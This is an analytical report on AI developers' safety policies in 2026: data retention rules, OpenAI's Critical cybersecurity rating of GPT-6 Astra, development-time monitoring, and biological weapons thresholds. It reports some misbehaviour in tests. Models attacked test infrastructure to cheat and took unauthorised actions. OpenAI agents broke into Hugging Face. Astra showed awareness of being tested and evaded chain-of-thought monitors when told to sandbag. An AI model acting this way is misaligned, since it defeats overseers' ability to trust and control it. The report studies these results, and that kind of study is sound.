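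Thirty days is also short for espionage, which can go on for months, so the stored data would hold only part of a slow campaign at any one time. Anthropic reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" but doesn't say how many cases it found only because it had kept the data. Its argument for retention is sound for campaigns made up of innocent-looking requests, but how often the stored data catches one is unknown.

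### Who can read the data, and for how long

Automated systems review the stored data first. By default, no Anthropic employee can read it. Only a small group of approved reviewers can gain access, and only through a controlled route, for example after the automated systems have flagged a conversation for potential harm. A log records each conversation they open, and they can't alter or suppress the entries. Eligible organisations can also hold their own encryption keys and receive logs of who has had access.

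Deletion after 30 days has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its safety systems flag a conversation. This was already true under ZDR. Anthropic calls such cases rare, but, as with blocked requests, many of the flagged conversations may belong to harmless users.

The legal exception has also worried analysts. Forrester, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, noted that the 30-day window matched the one in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government, and described safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" as adjacent concepts. The match is weak evidence of a connection, since the order covers models, not customers' prompts. The more ordinary concern is that a court can demand stored data that a company would otherwise have deleted.

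### How the setting differs between platforms

The rule is the same everywhere, but the company that handles the data and the place where the customer turns on retention both vary.

| Platform | Company that processes the data | Where the customer turns on retention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API (Anthropic's own platform) | Anthropic | One workspace at a time |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | One workspace at a time |
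| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | An account or a project, in each region |
| Google Cloud (Google-managed) | Google | The customer's Google Cloud settings |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | One Azure subscription at a time |

On the Claude API, an administrator selects 30-day retention for a workspace and accepts its terms. This can't be the default workspace, which always follows the organisation-wide setting. The organisation's other workspaces keep zero data retention (ZDR). A Foundry customer with ZDR needs a separate Azure subscription for Covered Models. Google Cloud also offers a version managed by Anthropic, which processes the data under the Claude API's retention policy.

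Amazon changed its arrangement after the launch. In June, AWS warned customers that once they opted in, their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". The only setting that unlocked Fable 5 sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic. The security research firm Securosis objected that this removed the main reason to use Bedrock, leaving customers with what was effectively Anthropic's own service with fewer features. The complaint was fair under the June terms but is now out of date, because by July Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers that the retained data would stay in AWS.

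Under the current terms, AWS stores the data and carries out any human review itself, without sharing the content with Anthropic. AWS's documents differ on how much its staff can read. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, while *Data retention* allows review of any request to these models. A customer with confidentiality duties should assume that the broader version applies until AWS confirms the narrower one.

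Under HIPAA, the US law on health information, a provider that handles patient data for a hospital or insurer needs a contract called a business associate agreement (BAA). Anthropic's BAA does not depend on zero data retention (ZDR). It permits storage with protections such as encryption and access logs, and Anthropic describes it as an alternative to ZDR for organisations with patient data. The 30-day rule therefore does not in itself prevent the use of Covered Models under a BAA.

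Anthropic's health-data terms for developers cover eligible features of the Claude API and Claude in Microsoft Foundry, but not Claude Code or Claude Platform on AWS. Customers on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform have to rely on that provider's compliance terms instead. Anthropic also keeps a separate list of the configurations in which customers with a business associate agreement (BAA) can use Covered Models, so a hospital needs to check that list as well as sign the agreement.

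### An example: moving to Fable 5.2 on Bedrock

A hypothetical company processes claims for several insurers. It uses Opus 4.8 on Bedrock and has set its whole AWS account to zero retention. It has promised the insurers by contract that nobody will store their documents after processing. It now wants to use Fable 5.2.

Bedrock has four retention modes, which run from the strictest to the most permissive:

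none < default < aws_review < provider_data_share

Fable 5.2 requires at least aws_review, which allows AWS to store and review the data. The company's account is set to none, so Bedrock would reject its requests. To use the model, it has to do the following:

1. Change any organisation-wide policy that forbids retention. Some companies use such a policy to stop staff from selecting any mode except none, and it would block the next step.
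2. Create a separate project for Fable 5.2 and set that project to aws_review. A project's setting overrides the account's, so the rest of the account can stay at none.
3. Check how its software connects to Bedrock. Projects work on only one of the service's two connection points, called bedrock-mantle. On the other, bedrock-runtime, the company would have to change the setting for its whole account in that region.
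4. Check where AWS processes its requests. If the company lets Bedrock send them to other regions, AWS stores the data in the region that handled the request, which may not be where the insurers expect it to be.

The company can keep zero retention for Opus 4.8, even in the new project. AWS does not store data from a model that permits zero retention, even if the customer's setting allows it. AWS keeps the documents and Anthropic does not receive them, so no new party holds the company's data.

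The company has to go back to the insurers. Before it sends their documents to Fable 5.2, it should tell them that AWS will store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, which region AWS will store them in, and that AWS staff may read some of them. Notice alone is probably not enough, because the company promised that nobody would store the documents. It would need the insurers to agree to new terms, and it could keep using Opus 4.8 for those that refuse. If it used the Claude API instead, Anthropic would hold the documents, and the company might also have to add Anthropic to its disclosed list of vendors.

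The company could try to avoid this by asking AWS for an exception. If AWS agreed, it would add "none" to the retention modes that Fable 5.2 accepts on the company's account, and the company could keep its current settings. But Anthropic offers the exception for customers' "own internal business applications", so a service for outside insurers may not qualify unless Anthropic has agreed separate terms for that product.

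### Objections from enterprises

Many large customers had the same problem as the claims company. Anthropic says that the businesses it consulted generally understood why it wanted the data, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model on those terms. A business that lets a new vendor hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers, amend their contracts, and meet internal rules on storage and audit.

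Human review was a separate problem for organisations bound by rules on who may see certain information, such as privileged legal material or drug safety reports. They wanted their own staff, who already had clearance, to investigate any alert. Encryption and access logs at Anthropic would not have solved this, because the reviewer would still have been an outsider.

The rule also led Microsoft, which sells Claude, to restrict its own staff's use of the new models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Willing also reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. This overstates the law, which regulates storage but does not prohibit all of it. Many firms were probably constrained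 more by what they had promised their own clients.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and the temporary exception

Anthropic responded around 1 September, when it launched Fable 5.1. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that lets customers store the data themselves while Anthropic's automated systems search it for misuse. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic later extended this temporary option to Fable 5.2.

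EFS has three parts, and customers can choose which of them to use:

- Customers can store the data in their own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
- They can encrypt it with keys that they control.
- They can have fully automated review, in which Anthropic's systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send alerts to the customer's own security staff. No Anthropic employee has to read the content.

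Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for the space and for moving data in and out.

Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, an American financial-security group, spent months working on the requirements for large banks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. They asked, among other things, when a person may look at the data.

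Anthropic kept the retention rule but made an exception for eligible customers. On 24 November its Covered Models page still gave 30 days as the default minimum, and a day later Anthropic said that none of the six models was available with ZDR "unless expressly authorized". A customer that has heard nothing from Anthropic or its cloud provider should assume that the rule applies. Some press reports went further than the announcement. Willing's headline was that Anthropic had dropped the requirement, although her article describes the company as backing away and explains the exception.

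The rollout had not got far by late November. Anthropic had aimed to make EFS broadly available during the autumn, but on 4 November AWS still described customer-held keys and customer-owned storage as plans, and on 24 November Anthropic said that EFS "will roll out in phases". Customers had to request access through a form, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that submitting it does not guarantee access. A few customers may already have had parts of the system, but most customers with an exception were probably using temporary ZDR.

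AWS says that eligible Bedrock customers will have ZDR under that exception through 31 December 2026, after which AWS will store all their traffic for up to 30 days. If customer-owned storage isn't available by then, these companies will face the original problem again in January 2027. Anthropic can also withdraw the exception earlier, for instance in response to misuse.

The temporary exception also weakens the protection that Anthropic said it needed. The usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply, but there are no stored prompts to search for patterns across many requests. Eligible companies are presumably less likely than anonymous customers to carry out attacks themselves, but their accounts are still worth stealing. Anthropic had said it struggled to detect stolen enterprise credentials without monitoring.

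At the launch of Fable 5.1, Anthropic described EFS as offering customers the same privacy as ZDR. This is accurate in that Anthropic's staff need not see or hold the content, but less accurate in that a copy of the data now exists where there was none before. The hypothetical claims company would still break its promise that nobody stores the insurers' documents, because it would be storing them itself. A company that had promised only to keep documents away from outside vendors would have much less trouble.

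### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had announced a similar system on 19 August, about two weeks before Anthropic's change. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only across several interactions. It mentioned people who coordinate across accounts or disguise an attack as routine research, and AI agents that continue after a user tells them to stop. OpenAI's proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, was meant to find such patterns without ending ZDR.

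Under OpenAI's design, the customer's prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against an account, but its staff do not see the content. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant material. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer held.

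Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's announcement with Anthropic's rule. Competition may have influenced when Anthropic announced its own system, but it probably did not produce the design, since the banks had already been working with Anthropic for months.

OpenAI seems to have got further with its rollout. By 23 November, its developer documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing among the data controls. Customers who use it must set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements.

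OpenAI also reserves the right to take ZDR away from individual customers for particular models, after written notice. It can do this in two ways:

- Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Its staff do not review the content unless the law requires them to.
- Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can store content that its classifiers flag, and its staff can read it. OpenAI may impose this only if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent activity that poses a severe risk.

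OpenAI's commitment to ZDR is therefore less firm than the title of its August post suggests. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic differ in their defaults. An approved OpenAI customer keeps ZDR until OpenAI gives notice that it is withdrawing it for a model, while an Anthropic customer has no ZDR for a Covered Model unless Anthropic grants an exception.

Bedrock sells models from both companies, but AWS retains their traffic differently. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, while for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 it stores all traffic. The OpenAI arrangement exposes much less customer data, but it would miss an intruder whose requests all looked ordinary to the classifier.

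Customer-held storage also makes it harder for both developers to detect an operation spread across several customers. An attacker with stolen accounts at five companies could divide an operation among them, and each company would store only its own part. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains in its announcement how it would connect those parts. OpenAI at least receives a category and severity for each alert, which might show that several customers had the same kind of problem in the same week. But if no company's part looked suspicious by itself, there would be no alerts to compare.

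## OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity level and GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. Astra was the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Anthropic's Covered Models designation mainly changes the terms on which customers can use a model, but OpenAI's Critical level also restricts what the company does with a model before customers can use it.

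### Five tests for tracking a risk

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for the risks it tracks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
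- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or would have no feasible way to stop it once it had begun.

Risks that OpenAI can study are more likely to pass the second test, so even a grave risk can lack a threshold. In 2025 the company moved nuclear weapons from its tracked risks to a list of research subjects, partly because it can't fully study them outside a classified setting.

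Cybersecurity remained on the tracked list. The scenarios in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system and the disruption of industrial control systems.

### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI rates a model High if it amplifies existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it opens new ones. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The usual bottleneck is skilled labour. Criminals already know how to break into a moderately well-defended company, but each intrusion takes an expert's time. A model removes this bottleneck if it can automate either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

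A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is to find zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write exploits for them without human help. The exploits must be "functional" and include the most damaging kinds, and success against one or two products is not enough. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal. For example, a person might ask the model to shut down a well-defended company's network, and the model would invent the method and carry it out.

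OpenAI worries most about novel attacks because defenders can't predict them. It also lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets.

Both thresholds depend on automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. A model that made every skilled intruder ten times as productive, but still needed the intruder, might therefore not count as High.

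The levels also differ in when OpenAI has to act:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Before external release | Also during development |
| Safeguards against the model's own harmful actions | Before large-scale internal use | Also during development |
| Security controls, such as protection against theft | During development | During development, to a stricter standard |
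| If OpenAI has not yet defined the required standard | Not applicable, as OpenAI has described one | Halt further development |

OpenAI can train a High model first and finish its misuse safeguards before launch. A Critical model needs safeguards earlier, because someone could steal it, or it could attack systems by itself, during development.

### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, first reads a Capabilities Report, which contains the results of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. The group considers all the evidence, so reaching that score does not automatically lead to a designation. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, for example by outside experts.

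If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reads a second report on the safeguards. It then recommends release, asks for more testing, or says that the safeguards are inadequate. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. As in the 2023 version, leadership can act without the group, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's leadership also chooses the group's members, who serve for one year, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. A member who opposes a release is therefore advising the people who decide whether to reappoint them. The 2025 critique predicted that neither the group nor the board would succeed in stopping something that leadership wanted. No public case tests this prediction. With Astra, leadership drew on the group's recommendation when it concluded that the safeguards were sufficient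 for a public launch.

It is also unclear how OpenAI now organises the staff who assess these risks. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month before the Astra assessment. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's models improved quickly at cybersecurity during 2025. On capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises taken from hacking competitions, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* said the company was planning as though each new model could reach High.

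On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model to be rated High, which OpenAI did as a precaution. The company also began a trusted access pilot, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public, and committed $10 million in credits to help defenders, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*.

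In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then gradually resumed this work.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had told the White House it would delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models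 because of cyber risk.

OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The Critical threshold was only partly responsible for these pauses. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. It later said it took the two-week pause after the incident to strengthen its training systems. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place.

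OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, and the release began on 3 September. OpenAI rates each model separately, and it treated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models it released on 22 September, as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity. Astra is High in biology and chemistry and below High in AI self-improvement.

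### OpenAI's evidence for Critical

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model it had rated High. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

That score probably overstates Astra's ability, because its training data may have included information about these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws published after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. It also found and used two zero-days during the test.

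The most relevant evidence comes from long trials on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. It had two targets:

- A widely used browser. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours.
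- A hardened operating system. Astra found several unknown flaws and used one of them to gain full control from an ordinary user's account, all within 12 hours.

Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive cyber ability, ran the main outside check of Astra's capabilities. The table shows its results alongside those from two of OpenAI's own tests.

| Test | Who ran it | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
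|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of compiled programs, best of four attempts | OpenAI | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Attacks on software like that used to contain models | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once | Irregular | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular's tests confirmed a large improvement, with Astra solving about 38% of the 226 challenges on real products and GPT-5.6 Sol about 15%. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. That is a small sample, since a model that solves a third of such challenges on average would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

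Astra also has limits on easier material. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

OpenAI's evidence is good for the parts of the definition that require working exploits and no human help, but weaker for the requirement that the exploits work on "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes only two expert-led trials of its own against hardened products, and Irregular's results don't extend those findings to other fully hardened systems. Irregular's results may differ from OpenAI's because of the targets, time limits and number of subagents.

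OpenAI was probably right to designate Astra anyway. The model had defeated two widely used and well-defended products in under two days each, and OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because attackers may find better ways to use it. If the designation was premature, it mostly caused delay and inconvenience.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

OpenAI's Critical safeguards also have to stop Astra from attacking systems without permission, and the evidence on this is mixed. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard cyber tasks and the opportunity to cheat by attacking the infrastructure around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried.

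In another test, OpenAI gave models the chance to find a message board where other AI agents seemed to be posting. In runs where a model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to communicate with them 84% of the time and took a specified unauthorised action 52% of the time. Astra tried to communicate 27% of the time and took none of the unauthorised actions.

Both results suggest that Astra stays within its authorised scope more often than Sol, but both come from OpenAI's own tests. In a 9 September update to the system card, OpenAI warned that a model may be unreliable elsewhere even if its alignment tests found no failures. In simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for Sol. This makes Astra's good behaviour in tests weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

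OpenAI relies partly on automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and while it acts. Astra is harder to monitor this way. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

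OpenAI tested this by telling both models to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect an attempt by Astra to hide its abilities. However, OpenAI had to instruct Astra to underperform, and its monitors did much better in some other tests when they could also see the model's actions.

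This weakness affects low ratings more than high ones. Astra could not have faked the exploits that led to its Critical designation, but its rating below High in AI self-improvement depends partly on the assumption that the model performed as well as it could.

### Restrictions during development

OpenAI began applying its stricter rules for Astra on 7 August, before it had confirmed the Critical level. Work with the model must take place in isolated environments. OpenAI designed the network controls so that one compromised program could not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. It also encrypts the model's checkpoints (saved versions) and restricts who can use them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that a model must pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as intended, before staff can use it internally.

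Monitoring changed too. OpenAI already required it for reinforcement learning and for evaluations that gave tools to models at Sol's level or above. For Astra, the company extended this requirement to every use with tools. The monitoring works in stages:

1. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text.
2. If something looks wrong, more powerful automated systems examine the model's actions and reasoning.
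3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the concerning activity coming to light.
4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. An agent could do a great deal while people investigate, so the isolation has to hold during that time.

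### The public version and Daybreak

OpenAI trained the public version of Astra to refuse advanced cyber requests and added classifiers that can interrupt an answer before the user sees it. On prompts designed to get around the model's own refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a stricter version that also refuses most dual-use work.

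Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI, which had access to the model's private reasoning in its own searches, did find new techniques that got the model to help with exploits. The company says it added defences against them.

Vetted users can use more of the model's cyber capabilities through Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI also calls Daybreak access. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals verify their identity. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue, the tier for defensive work. At launch, OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to expand Daybreak Blue later.

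Astra will do much more for users with Daybreak Blue access. With ordinary access, the model completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. Its completion rate for red-teaming, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses, rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Access still depends on the task as well as the user's identity, since even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests.

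OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API, the interface that developers use, stops. A company that runs Astra unattended overnight could lose hours of work to one false alarm. OpenAI's post on 1 September gives no estimate of how often the safeguards interrupt harmless tasks.

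Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, argued that without proper safeguards the same capabilities would make attackers more effective. Daybreak reduces this problem for organisations that can pass its checks, but does less for unpaid open-source maintainers who have not been verified.

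Astra's designation did not end zero data retention, as Anthropic's designation of its Covered Models did. OpenAI says that its monitoring for harmful actions by the model respects zero-data-retention contracts, although customers with these contracts may get a less detailed explanation when the monitoring stops a task. How much OpenAI can monitor depends on how a developer connects to the model. Some API requests carry nothing that links them to earlier ones, so OpenAI can check them individually but can't assemble the whole sequence or pause it automatically.

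### The missing standard for Critical models

When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, it had not worked out which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model. It promised to halt further development until it had specified them. The 2025 critique identified this gap and also objected that OpenAI's general test, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, doesn't define how sure the company has to be.

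OpenAI wrote in the same document that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It designated and released Astra while that update was still pending. OpenAI had not firmly promised to update the framework first, but doing so would have given outsiders a standard for judging the release.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed the rule to halt. It paused a large amount of work in August but continued some training and evaluation of Astra under stricter controls. In the company's favour, the rule applies to models that have reached Critical, and OpenAI believed its safeguards were sufficient by the time it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. However, the framework also calls for extra safeguards on models OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI designed those safeguards and judged them adequate within the same few weeks. The public has only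 a summary of OpenAI's internal safeguards report.

OpenAI's leadership can also change the framework that binds it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, but leadership decides, as it does for releases. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must then announce the change, determine that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The 2025 critique approved of these conditions but did not trust OpenAI to keep to them.

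OpenAI answers such criticism by calling the framework a "living document" that it should revise as it learns. In August 2026 it said the framework was meant to help it recognise new capabilities and plan its response, but that the new risks required an approach that went beyond the current text. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company denied its new measures were simply a reaction to the breach.

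This is a good reason to revise the rules, since no one in 2025 could have written a detailed standard for a model like Astra with much confidence. But the objection remains that OpenAI writes the standard, applies it and decides when to replace it. The August pauses show that the company was willing to accept real setbacks under this arrangement, but not that the framework would have forced it to pause if leadership had wanted to continue.

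### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, but as of late November 2026 the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest one published. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October. The Model Spec is a separate document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave and does not set the High and Critical levels.

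OpenAI has described the planned changes only in outline. It wants to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, and to take more account of the environments models work in. It also intends to involve outside organisations, but has not said whether any of them will have power over decisions.

The rules OpenAI adopted in August suggest what the new framework may contain. They already require monitoring during training for models at Sol's level, which is High. If OpenAI adds this requirement to the framework, it will have more duties when developing High models, and the difference between High and Critical will shrink. Until OpenAI publishes a standard for Critical, its written rule is still to halt development of the next model that reaches that level.

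## Chemical and biological weapons thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Astra's Critical rating was for cybersecurity, but Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their safeguards because of biological weapons risks more than a year earlier, Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Both companies acted because they could not rule out that their model could help someone make a weapon, though neither had shown that it could.

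### Who gets help, and with what

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry divide the risk similarly.

| Level | Who the model helps | What it helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
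| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | Develop and use a novel weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone with laboratory equipment | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the production of a regulated or novel one | Not stated |

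Under Anthropic's current policy, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to such weapons. With the model, the team could do the whole job, from design to use, without having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that speeds up most of the work does not qualify if the team still needs that specialist.

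Because the dates in the last column are fixed, small improvements from one model to the next add up.

OpenAI focuses its tests on biology because biological threats could be more severe, and it also uses the results as indicators for chemistry. A High rating in this category is therefore only indirect evidence about a model's ability in chemistry.

### How Anthropic changed CB-2

Anthropic first added a threshold of this kind in March 2025, for models that could substantially uplift weapons development by "moderately resourced state programs". Later wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes that version as focused on moderately resourced teams with expert backing.

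The current wording took effect on 26 May 2026. Anthropic said it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern" and covered the change again in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to ConductAtlas, the company called the revision a clarification.

That description understates the change. A model that shortened a weapons team's work from a year to a month would significantly help the team, but would not necessarily replace its missing specialist. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in August, Anthropic said its models might give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic would have found that conclusion much harder to reach under the old wording.

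Anthropic had a reasonable case for being more specific. Almost any good research assistant "significantly helps" a biologist, so the old threshold might soon have covered every strong model, including those that added little danger. But the new wording concentrates on one route to a weapon, in which a model replaces scarce experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted this as a sensible main scenario but worried about ignoring the others. For example, a team might already have a specialist and lack only the time or staff to test enough ideas.

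### What each level requires

For CB-1 models, Anthropic commits to maintaining safeguards it calls ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, ongoing searches for jailbreaks, and security against theft. For CB-2 models, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

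Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. At CB-2, a developer should be able to make a strong case that neither using the model nor stealing it would make even well-funded attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security close to SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations if other developers do not.

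However, Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether its models have crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the corresponding standard. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's security is still at ASL-3, which is not designed to stop nation states. If Anthropic declared that a model had reached CB-2, it would probably have to admit that it fell short of its own recommendation. Anthropic therefore has a motive to find that a model has not crossed the threshold, although the finding may still be correct.

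OpenAI's requirements at High and Critical are mostly the same as in cybersecurity, including halting development at Critical. If a model is Critical in biology, OpenAI also commits to supporting better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

These requirements are useful only if the safeguards are running. Anthropic disclosed in August that conversations with contractors who rated its models' answers had bypassed the biology classifiers for almost a year. Mowshowitz reports that the company had marked this traffic as internal use, and that the lapse involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. None of them had needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers. Anthropic worried mainly that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere.

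### Three kinds of evidence

In a knowledge test, a model answers difficult questions about biology or chemistry, and the developer compares its score with that of human experts. This measures the model's knowledge and reasoning. The score may overstate the danger, because laboratory work also requires hands-on skill. It can also fail to show progress once models answer nearly every question correctly. Anthropic now gives more weight to how well a model supports someone through a long project.

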